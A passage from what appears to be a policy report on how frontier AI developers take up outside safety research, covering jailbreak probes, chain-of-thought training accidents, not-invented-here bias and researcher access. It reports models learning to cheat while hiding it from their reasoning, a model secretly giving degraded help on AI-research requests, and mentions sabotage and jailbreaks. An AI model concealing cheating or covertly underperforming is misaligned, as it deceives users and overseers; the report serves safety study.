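The team also compared the probe with a language-model classifier, a second model that classifies each prompt as an attack or not. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the classifier, had an error rate of 2.04 per cent, against 2.64 per cent for the selected probe, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. But the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for doubtful ones produced fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

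The probe was still weak against disguised requests. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them and Flash missed 21 per cent. Google nevertheless drew on this research to put probes against cyberattacks into the version of Gemini that the public uses, so they count as "shipped" on the adoption ladder.

Adding probes to Gemini took a separate group of engineers. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for this work, about twice the number of authors on their paper. Shah and Farquhar describe the probes as a complex change that touched many parts of Google's infrastructure. They think it helped that the company's policy on severe risks had prompted staff to start work well before the probes were needed.

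The case fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory, since a company without its own probe researchers could hardly have repaired the published design. It also shows how much work remains after a developer recognises a good idea. Google had to adapt the design even though probes take little compute and don't change the model's weights, and even though it wanted the problem solved. A technique that changes the weights would need similar adaptation, and the changed model would still have to meet all of Shah's hundred requirements.

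### A practice that failed in execution

A developer may accept a safety practice and still fail to carry it out. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps with safety because a model that is about to cheat on a task will often write that it intends to. If training penalises such remarks, the model may learn to leave them out and go on cheating. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought hidden from the process that assigns rewards. Shah and Farquhar, whose team argued for preserving the chain of thought, describe a tentative industry consensus that it matters.

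Anthropic broke this rule by accident while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. In about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the code that assigned rewards access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of problems in science and engineering. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it.

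Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error that exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, near the end of its training. The article's explanation, which it labels as speculation, is that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. Redwood Research guesses that one person could have noticed the larger error in the earlier models in a few hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable way to prevent it.

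The first guess is plausible. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, someone who inspects 100 at random has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing no faulty ones. But the smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same inspection would miss it at least 99 per cent of the time. An inspector also has to know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault. Redwood Research thinks poor communication about this may have been part of the problem.

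*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar accident at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, but it allowed Google to measure the harm. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61 per cent, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of its cheats that it failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its cheating less.

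Neither accident happened because Anthropic had rejected the practice, though Redwood Research points out that the company didn't rely much on readable reasoning when arguing that its models were safe. Redwood doesn't regard the accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It praises OpenAI, which seems to have avoided the problem, and has heard that staff there continue to put a lot of effort into avoiding it. Keeping a technique in use therefore takes effort that might otherwise go into implementing a new one.

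### Choosing between two techniques

Limited capacity can favour modest techniques over ambitious ones. Suppose a safety team is considering two outside techniques, A and B. Technique A would do much more good than B if it worked, but it is harder to build and more likely to damage something else in the model.

| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if shipped | 10 | 4 |
| Work required | 40 engineer-weeks | 5 engineer-weeks |
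| Chance of passing all checks | 30% | 80% |
| Expected value | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Expected value per engineer-week | 0.075 | 0.64 |

If the team is short of engineers, it will choose B, because B's expected value per week of work is more than eight times A's. Even if A were certain to pass, its expected value would be only 0.25 per week, still less than B's. With its original 30 per cent chance of passing, A would have to take less than five weeks to match B.

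The choice is much closer if the team has plenty of engineers but can make only one change to the next model. The expected values are then 3.0 and 3.2, and A would have the higher value if its chance of passing rose to 33 per cent. A researcher trying to improve A would therefore want to know what the developer is short of. More tests for side effects might change the developer's choice in the second case but would make little difference in the first.

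The team's choice of B is reasonable each time, but it may turn out badly in the long run. If there is always another small technique to try, the team will never try A. This matters most if A addresses a danger that the smaller techniques don't. For example, ten improvements to how politely a model refuses requests won't protect anyone from a model that deliberately sabotages its owner's work.

### Is capacity just a matter of priorities?

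A company largely decides its own capacity by choosing how many engineers to hire and how long to delay a launch. Technique A needs 40 engineer-weeks, less than a year of one person's time and a tiny part of the cost of a frontier model. A critic can fairly say that a frontier developer too busy to try a promising safety technique has chosen to prioritize other work.

Some of the evidence supports the critic. Anthropic said it left certain problems alone because it hadn't invested in the necessary analysis, and if Redwood Research is right, a few person-weeks of work could have prevented the larger of Anthropic's training accidents. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind was hiring considerably less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also try to keep the time before a launch as short as possible, and safety staff can ask for more time, but not an unlimited amount. Shah's team only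 advises, and senior executives, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, make the final decision.

Google's treatment of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, shows even more clearly how a developer's priorities affect its interest in outside research. Outsiders published a lot of research on jailbreaks when models were weaker, and some took the failures as proof that companies couldn't control their models. Shah explained that Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks, because it didn't think those models could help anyone do serious harm. Once the models became more capable, it began working on defences and wanted outside research on the subject.

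However, more money can't remove every limit, at least not quickly. New engineers take time to learn a complicated system, and experienced ones have to stop their own work to teach them. Changes to the same model can also interfere with one another. Ten changes form 45 pairs that might interact badly, and 20 changes form 190, so a company that doubled its staff and its list of changes would have about four times as many pairs to check. It could spend longer on testing, but that would delay the new model and any safety improvements in it.

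Developers don't publish figures on how many safety changes and how many commercial ones go into each model. Such figures would help show whether limited capacity or the developer's priorities keep safety techniques out. If both kinds of change were equally hard to get in, that would point to a general shortage of capacity, but if commercial changes got in much more easily, priorities would be the better explanation. The cases above suggest that capacity is a real limit within a single model cycle but depends increasingly on priorities over several years. If a promising technique misses one model, the engineers may have run out of time, but if it misses several in a row, the company has probably decided that other work matters more.

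## Rejecting outside ideas because they come from outside

A company may also turn down a technique because of not-invented-here bias, which means rating an idea below its merits because it came from outside the group. VDMA, a German engineering association, met what looks like an extreme case when it invited outsiders to solve six technical problems that its member companies had left unsolved. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) reports that each problem attracted nearly 20 proposals, many of them feasible and well thought out. The companies adopted none of them, and their developers insisted on finding their own solutions.

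Bias is only one possible reason a frontier developer might not adopt an outside technique. Its staff may have tested the technique and found that it doesn't work on their models. They may also have had no time to try it, or think it solves a problem that doesn't matter much. Whatever the reason, an outsider sees only that the next model comes out without the technique.

A company is biased against outside ideas if it would have treated the same technique more favorably had one of its own employees invented it. An unbiased company would still have rejected an employee's technique if it didn't work or solved an unimportant problem, and would still have delayed it if it needed scarce engineers.

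### What studies of the bias have measured

In *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980), Katz and Allen studied 50 project groups at one American corporation's research site. They published the results in a journal as *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982). On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the site's 345 professionals listed the people they had talked to about work. Managers separately rated each group's technical performance on a seven-point scale.

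Performance rose and then fell with the time members had spent on the project. The average rating was 4.29 for groups with an average tenure below 18 months, between 4.82 and 4.89 for those with 18 months to five years, and 4.07 for those with more. The engineers' age didn't explain the decline, because it had almost no relation to performance once Katz and Allen accounted for tenure.

Among groups with an average tenure of at least two and a half years, those with longer tenure talked less to professionals outside the company, such as university researchers and consultants, as the bias would predict. But their members also talked less to one another, although Katz and Allen had expected them to rely on one another more. In the 12 development groups, weaker contact with the company's other divisions explained low ratings better than weaker contact with outside professionals did.

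Katz and Allen suggested that long-serving members may become more specialised and settle into routines, which could cut them off from everybody even if they had no particular prejudice against outsiders. The study recorded conversations and did not examine whether any group had rejected a good outside idea, so it is better evidence of isolation than of bias. If the pattern held at AI developers, it would be a concern mainly in teams that had stayed together for five years or more.

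Later researchers studied attitudes rather than conversations. In a 2015 review, David Antons and Frank Piller defined the bias as a negative attitude towards knowledge from another discipline, organisation or place. They complained that many studies mentioned the bias without defining it, and asked what people gain from such an attitude. As Hannen and colleagues summarise the review, the attitude can protect an engineer's professional identity, or the standing of a whole group, such as combustion engine specialists at a carmaker that is switching to electric motors. It can also shield people's beliefs and values from challenge, or let them enjoy having had the idea themselves. Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) observed the first motive at NASA, where some research staff rejected outside solutions to preserve their professional identity, while others came to see their jobs differently and used the solutions.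 A safety researcher who has spent years on one approach may feel equally threatened by a rival approach from a university.

Hannen and colleagues tried to measure the attitude in 565 research projects, each with an outside partner. Participants rated the partner's information on six scales, such as trustworthy to untrustworthy. The combined score ran from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher scores meant a more negative attitude. The average was only 2.23, and 56 projects, about one in ten, scored well above 4. People with more negative attitudes reported using less of the partner's knowledge, by about 6 per cent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between participants).

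Trying to see a project from the partner's point of view may be a remedy. In the survey, the estimated effect of a negative attitude on the project's success was about 40 per cent smaller among people who often did this than among people who seldom did. But a survey can't show that training people in this habit would help. The survey's measure also counts some fair judgements as bias, because a participant who had received poor information would rightly call it superficial and make little use of it.

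An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the idea the same and changing what evaluators know about its source. Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues did this at a large multinational company in *Blinded by the person?* (2023). Some managers rated employees' ideas without knowing who had proposed them, while others saw the proposer's name, unit and location. The researchers had predicted a bias against women and against people from other units and places but found none. An online experiment gave the same result.

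In a further study, Dahlander and colleagues found that people overestimate the size of such biases. Anecdotes about not-invented-here bias should therefore be treated with some caution, even though all 32 research professionals interviewed by Hannen and colleagues could recall a case that had hurt their organisation. But every proposer in the field experiment worked for the same company as the managers, so its result may not apply to university researchers whom the managers don't know.

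How strongly employees resist an outside idea seems to depend on where it comes from. *In search for the not-invented-here syndrome* (Hussinger and Wastyn, 2016) found that employees were more likely to resist knowledge from similar organisations, which in practice meant competitors. By that logic, OpenAI's staff would resist a method from Anthropic more than one from a university. A company's culture may also contribute. *Not invented here* (Burcharth and Fosfuri, 2015) linked the attitude to how companies teach new employees to identify with the group, and some AI developers have a strong sense of mission.

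Competition can also make managers more open to outside ideas. In several studies summarised in the journal Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes, Hong, Venkataramani and Yang found that managers welcomed outside ideas when they feared falling behind, and resisted them when they worried about compatibility with existing systems. The worry about compatibility tended to have the stronger effect. That worry is often justified at an AI developer, because changing a model's weights can have side effects.

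### The case against AI developers

The argument that frontier developers have the bias depends on four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Developers leave good outside techniques unused | Techniques that work on production models at an acceptable cost but stay out of products |
| Developers treat similar techniques from their own staff better | Records of what happened to inside and outside proposals of equal quality |
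| The origin of a technique causes the difference | A comparison in which only the stated origin changes |
| The lower rating affects what developers ship | Decisions that would have gone the other way with a fair rating |

Most published evidence on AI developers consists of counts of papers and citations, which don't address any of these claims directly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of the papers and mechanistic interpretability for 24 per cent. No paper was mainly about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers or the dangers of several AI systems interacting, although researchers elsewhere were exploring both subjects.

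The history of AI control suggests that these gaps don't mean the companies dismissed outside ideas. The three companies had published nothing in that category by mid-2024. Yet Rohin Shah, whose team at Google DeepMind drew on Redwood Research's work on control, later told 80,000 Hours that in the medium term the company would probably use control to argue that its internal use of Gemini was safe from misalignment. The count also leaves out unpublished work, and companies have a good reason not to publish some defences against misuse, because attackers could study them.

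In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted citations to a larger sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers, which came from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities produced about twice as many papers as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. Joint papers don't explain these companies' lead, because Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper according to its authors' employers.

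These figures show whose work other researchers cite, but not whose work the companies cite or use. A company's paper may attract citations because it is good, because it concerns a famous model, or because few others could afford the experiment. Strauss and colleagues also found that only academics still paid attention to ethics and to unjustified differences in how models treat people. A university group working on these topics may hear nothing from developers simply because the developers have chosen to study other problems.

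Records of adoption would be more useful than citations, but they could make a company look heavily biased against outsiders even if it applied the same standard to everyone. Suppose a company considers 100 techniques from its own staff and 100 from outsiders. It adopts 30 per cent of the techniques that someone has tested on a large model and 5 per cent of the rest, whoever invented them. If insiders have tested 80 of their techniques this way and outsiders have tested 20 of theirs, the company will adopt 25 inside techniques and 10 outside ones.

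Reporting on the field's social life further supports the suspicion, but it draws the line between insiders and outsiders differently. Transformer describes a safety community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often share funders, friends and sometimes homes. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established literature and "reinvent" its methods. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, said that a stranger needs vetting, while someone familiar is "just so much easier".

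This community includes nonprofits such as Redwood and Apollo as well as the companies' own safety teams. A developer could therefore welcome an idea from Redwood and overlook an equally good one from university researchers the community doesn't know. People can also miss a paper, even one from a frontier developer, without being prejudiced against it. Shah thinks that Google DeepMind's safety papers get less attention than they might because ideas in the field spread by word of mouth and the team has historically worked in London, away from much of the conversation.

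### Bias or priority?

Google DeepMind's early lack of interest in outside research on jailbreaks is hard to classify. Shah explained that the company saw little danger of misuse at the time and thought of safety as protecting users from harm the model caused unintentionally. Now that its models are stronger, Shah said, the company would "definitely use" such research.

By Shah's account, Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried" to stop jailbreaks, so it neglected inside and outside work alike. An outside researcher with a good defence might well have blamed the early silence on bias, but a company biased against outsiders would have ignored their defences while building its own. Bias also wouldn't explain why a company would become more interested in outside work as its models become more dangerous. Google's later behaviour fits Shah's account too, since the probes it added to Gemini to catch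 cyberattacks built on published research, including some from its competitor Anthropic.

The case therefore looks much more like a difference in priorities. However, Shah was describing an employer's past decisions from memory, and bias could have influenced those priorities. For example, staff could have given misuse a lower priority because the warnings about it came from outsiders. The company's internal risk assessments from those years might show whether its staff had reached their view independently.

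A company's sincere priorities can also be mistaken. Defences take time to develop, and if a company shows no interest until the danger is close, the researchers who could have helped may have moved on to other work.

### When outside results deserve a discount

Developers have some good reasons to trust outside results less than their own. Shah complained to 80,000 Hours about poorly tuned baselines in academic research. A baseline is the standard method researchers compare a new one with, and it may perform badly until someone adjusts its settings. Suppose a new method cuts harmful answers from 20 to 10 per cent, while the baseline cuts them only to 16. If a few days of adjustment would have brought the baseline down to 11, the new method's real advantage is one percentage point instead of six. Shah didn't think academics usually neglect the baseline on purpose. They have an incentive to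 publish new methods, and readers can't easily tell how much effort went into tuning the old one.

Outsiders also tend to work with smaller models, and their results may weaken in a more realistic setting, as happened when OpenAI tested an outside dataset. An academic team may not have checked its method for side effects.

Discounting outside work is fair only if the discount responds to evidence. A developer can reasonably expect little from an unknown group's paper before its staff have read it. But if the paper has a well-tuned baseline, results from a large model and a check for side effects, staff should rate it as highly as they would if it came from a colleague, and they are biased if they don't. They should be equally suspicious of weak baselines in their own work, since company researchers can also become too fond of their methods.

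### How to test for the bias

A blinded experiment at several frontier developers could separate bias from judgement. It would extend the design of Dahlander and colleagues to proposals from real outsiders. An independent team would collect, say, 60 unpublished proposals for safety techniques, half from the developers' own staff and half from outside researchers. The team would rewrite them in the same two-page format so that style didn't reveal the source. Employees who help decide what goes into a model would then rate them. For each proposal, only half the raters would see where it came from.

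Raters would separately score the strength of the evidence, the importance of the problem, the engineering time required and the overall value. If outside proposals scored well on evidence but badly on importance, the main obstacle would be a difference in priorities. The overall scores might look like these invented ones.

| Average overall score out of 7 | Origin hidden | Origin shown |
|---|---|---|
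| Inside proposals | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Outside proposals | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Raters score outside proposals 1.3 points lower than inside ones when they know where the proposals came from, and 0.6 points lower when they don't. The 0.6-point gap reflects differences between the proposals themselves, and knowing the origin accounts for the other 0.7 points.

Part of that 0.7 could still be sound judgement, because raters may have learned from experience that outside results often fail on large models. To find out, the developers would have to build and test a random selection of the proposals, including some that the raters disliked. If the scores from raters who knew the origin predicted the results better than the blind scores did, knowing the origin helped the raters judge the proposals. If those scores predicted the results worse because good outside proposals had received low scores, the raters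 were biased. Building and testing the proposals would be the expensive part of the study, and developers might agree to test only a few.

The experiment would also need a fair number of raters. If fifty people each rated 12 proposals, they would produce 600 scores, or 150 for each cell of the table. If individual scores typically differed from the average by 1.2 points, the margin of error on the 0.7 would be about 0.4 at best. The study could detect a bias of 0.7 points but would probably miss one of 0.2.

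In such a small field, some raters would recognise a proposal even without a name on it. The researchers could ask raters afterwards to guess where each proposal came from, then check whether the results changed when they excluded ratings with correct guesses. Raters who suspected that the study was about bias might also be more generous to outsiders than usual. In *Assessing the not-invented-here syndrome*, Antons and colleagues (2017) ran four studies with 1,238 participants and developed an implicit measure of negative attitudes to outside ideas, which doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. A similar measure could show whether raters' attitudes were more negative than their scores suggested.

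The researchers could also give each rater an imaginary budget of engineer-weeks to divide among the proposals, which would show whether lower scores led to different decisions. If a team has time for only three techniques, bias that moves an outside proposal from tenth place to fifteenth does not affect whether the team adopts it.

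## What outsiders can and cannot do without access to the models

Even a developer with time to spare and no bias against outsiders will want evidence that a technique works on its own model. Outside researchers often can't produce that evidence because the leading American models are closed. Customers can send these models prompts but can't access their weights.

### What access consists of

Model access is a set of separate permissions that determine what a person may do with a model, and a researcher may have one without the others. People who download an open-weight model usually can't see its training data. A government tester may use an unreleased model with its filters switched off but never see its weights.

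| Permission | What the researcher can do | Safety work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send inputs and read outputs | Testing a filter or monitor that works outside the model |
| Token probabilities | See how probable each possible next token is | Estimating how often a rare failure will happen |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Trying a new set of safety examples |
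| Activations | Read the model's internal signals, and sometimes alter them | Building probes |
| Weights | Copy the model and change any part of it | Removing dangerous knowledge so that retraining can't easily restore it |
| Training data | Search or sample the documents used in training | Filtering data, or tracing bad behaviour to its source |
| Unreleased checkpoints | Use versions saved during training or before release | Finding the stage at which a bad behaviour appears |
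| Hidden reasoning | Read the full chain of thought, where customers may get a summary | Building monitors that catch a plan to cheat |
| Best internal models as assistants | Have them write code and run experiments | Any project that depends on a lot of programming |

Even a small amount of extra access, such as seeing token probabilities, can save outside researchers a lot of work. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher who can only send prompts needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A researcher who can also see token probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.

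Scores are also useful for judging filters. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. Researchers can't compute it for a closed model that returns only a verdict, because the calculation needs a score for each item.

Studying a model requires different access from using it as an assistant. A group that studies how models learn to cheat may want to fine-tune a model and read its reasoning, and may not mind if the model is a year old. A group that writes a lot of experimental code wants the best coding model available and may not need to see its activations.

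### Access levels for evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for describing access. It distinguishes black-box access (prompts and outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals, and some fine-tuning) and white-box access (full use of the internals). It then defines three access levels by combining these with information about the model and time to study it.

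| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, checkpoints, versions without refusal training, full reasoning, filters that can be switched off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, sampling settings, token probabilities and filter responses | AL1 plus tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 |
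| AL3 | AL2 plus all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and direct use of the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and safety datasets | More than 20 |

Gradients show how a small change to each weight would alter the model's output. The system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything.

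Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. They think developers can already provide AL2. When they wrote in January 2026, evaluators were getting much less access than that. Outside evaluators had received about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

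The levels were meant for people who test models for dangerous capabilities, and makers of safety techniques have different needs. An evaluator measures a nearly finished model. Someone with a midtraining method needs an earlier checkpoint, and after applying the method must repeat the later stages of training and check for damage to the model's other abilities. Even AL3 doesn't include the developer's post-training process or its tests for side effects. Twenty working days may be enough to look for dangerous abilities but is very little time to develop a training method. The maker of an action monitor, by contrast, may need only AL1 and some realistic records of agents at work.

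### How a closed model keeps a technique out

A result from a small open-weight model may not carry over to a large closed one, as OpenAI found when it tried Tice and colleagues' documents on its own model. The larger model may already have the good behaviour, or later training may remove the effect. Outsiders could not have run OpenAI's trial because they lacked access to the model.

A technique can also work better on large models than on small ones. Having a model check its own reasoning, for example, may do nothing for a small model that reasons badly but help a large one a great deal. A researcher who can test only the small model may abandon the idea before any developer hears of it.

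When a result does look promising, the developer has to spend engineering time to find out whether it holds. For example, if outsiders proposed 20 techniques, four of which would work on a particular developer's model, and each trial took ten engineer-weeks, the developer would need 200 engineer-weeks to find the four, or 50 for each success. If outsiders could run a preliminary test on the real model and rule out 12 of the 16 failures, the developer would have to try only eight techniques, which would take 80 engineer-weeks, or 20 for each success. Providing this access would use up some of the time saved, but a developer short of engineers might still benefit overall.

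Outsiders also can't solve problems they don't know about. A university group could have guessed that Gemini's long prompts might make the published probes fail, and tested this on an open model, but it could hardly have known that the memory limits of Google's chips would make the obvious remedy impractical.

### Who got access in 2026

Evaluators made the most visible gains in access. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026).

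Companies grant this kind of access voluntarily and can withdraw it, even from an institute with official standing and years of experience. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

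Developers have also occasionally helped people who build safety techniques. An older inventory, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, records that OpenAI let a few academics fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023 and that Anthropic gave some researchers about $1,000 of free use. It lists almost no outsiders who could fine-tune Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's best models.

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave outside researchers information about how people use Claude, but no special access to the model. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes the pilot, run with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. Each group wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received categories and totals, but not the conversations.

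The terms protected the researchers' independence fairly well. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but the groups were free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the categories in each study, mostly because those categories described ways around safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted. That was sensible for a pilot, but it excluded researchers Anthropic did not know, even those with good ideas.

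Usage data could help someone design a filter. If many people ask about viruses for ordinary reasons, a filter that blocks the word will annoy them. But to check whether a new filter would block the right prompts, the designer needs the prompts themselves, not just totals. The format also made mistakes hard to catch. The groups had to practise on a public set of conversations, which contains more casual and creative writing than Claude usually gets. Some questions that had worked on the public set gave misleading results on the real data.

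### Restrictions on the strongest models

Meanwhile, outsiders found it harder to use the newest models at all. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, to a few trusted organisations. Three days later, after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using Fable (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended the model for everyone until 30 June (*AISN #76*).

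OpenAI faced similar limits. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and objected to making it the normal way to release models. A developer's support might therefore not be enough to guarantee safety researchers access. A team with members in London and Toronto could have lost access to Anthropic's model overnight even with the company's full support.

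Special access programmes mostly served people who defend computer systems. Anthropic was planning one that would give more vetted users access to Mythos 5, but had no clear timetable, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI gave vetted security researchers and partners in government and business unrestricted use of its cybersecurity models. A group working on how to make models honest didn't obviously qualify for either programme.

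Anthropic also set Fable up to detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and to give less effective help with them, without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that this would stop academics from measuring the model properly or using it for research in the public interest. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, while critics suspected it wanted to hold back competitors.

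Anthropic apologised within days and made the restriction visible, but didn't remove it. According to company statements quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it would send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The change mattered a good deal to researchers because a refusal slows an experiment, but secretly degraded help may make it worthless.

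It is hard to tell how much the safeguards hindered safety work, because researchers who replied to Nardo's *Model access for third parties* (2026) in the following weeks gave conflicting accounts. One said that cybersecurity safeguards were a huge problem for work on AI control. Another found that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even with toy models. A third had used Fable for about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models without trouble. According to the same discussion, Apollo didn't have a version of Fable without the restrictions on AI research, whereas METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without such safeguards before its release.

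### Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers who can use a model may still worry about being punished for testing it. Anyone developing a defence against jailbreaks has to try jailbreaks, which a company's terms of service may forbid. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Researchers who broke the rules risked losing their accounts or being sued.

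Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish people who test their models in good faith. Computer security has a precedent for this: many software companies make such promises, the field has accepted customs for reporting flaws, and America's Department of Justice has safeguards for researchers. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection.

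Anthropic has since moved a little in this direction. In July 2026, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks that bring out Fable's cybersecurity abilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But someone studying whether Fable deceives its users would need a broader promise.

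A safe harbour would place very little burden on developers and would help researchers who have no contacts at the companies. It would do less for people who make safety techniques, because permission to attack a model doesn't include permission to retrain it.

### Model access parity

Nardo discusses access to models as assistants, and calls the difference between what a developer's employees can use and what outsiders can use a "model access gap". A small gap is called "model access parity". By one proposed test, parity holds if an outsider would rather work 20 per cent faster than switch to the insiders' model.

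Nardo listed five possible causes of a gap, starting with the most serious. A company may never release its best model, or may release it months after its own staff begin using it. The public version may have safeguards that hinder outsiders' work. Outsiders may not be able to afford as much use as insiders, and employees may be able to tune the model to their own tasks. Nardo expected the last three to matter less, partly because donors might spend billions of dollars on computing for outside groups.

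The best internal models might give 2 to 60 times more uplift than the best public ones during the months when outside work matters most, according to one estimate. Uplift is how many times faster people work with a model's help. Nobody has measured a gap of that size. The estimate is based on projections for 2028 and 2029 from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nardo tabulated the projections for software research in July 2026. The last column of the table below divides the insiders' uplift by the outsiders'.

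| Date | Uplift from the newest internal model | With a model three months behind | With a model six months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 189 times |

All the 2029 figures come from one forecast curve, read at different dates. With a three-month delay, outsiders have in May what insiders had in February. If uplift doubles every *d* months and outsiders wait *L* months, insiders have an advantage of a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). In the projection, uplift doubles every three or four weeks by early 2029, so a three-month delay gives insiders a very large advantage. If uplift doubled every six months, the same delay would give them a factor of only 1.4.

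Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders will do much of their work in fields where AI helps less than it does with software. For example, AI might speed up only half the work in a project, with the other half spent on meetings and waiting for results. Making the first half 84 times faster would make the whole project 1.98 times faster, while making it nine times faster would make the project 1.8 times faster. The insiders' advantage would fall from about 9 times to 1.1 times.

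The estimate is therefore a warning about what could happen if AI research speeds up enormously, and we can infer little from it about the gap in 2026. If the warning proved right, a developer whose staff worked nine times faster could often build its own version of a technique before the outsider had finished testing the original. Outsiders would still be needed for work that insiders neglect or that the public wouldn't trust insiders to do, such as auditing their own employer.

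### Why developers refuse access

Developers most fear theft of the weights, because anyone with a copy has the whole product. More limited access also leaks information. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. The usual answer is structured access, in which outsiders run approved operations through an online interface while the weights stay with the developer. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, suggest giving each researcher the least access that the work requires. A group building probes would then receive activations but not weights.

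Leaks of methods are harder to prevent, because people remember what they have seen. An outsider who works with several developers may accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and records of which files each visitor opens. These measures suit professional auditors, who can deliver confidential reports, better than doctoral students, who have to publish. A student may be unable to explain why a method works without describing the model it works on.

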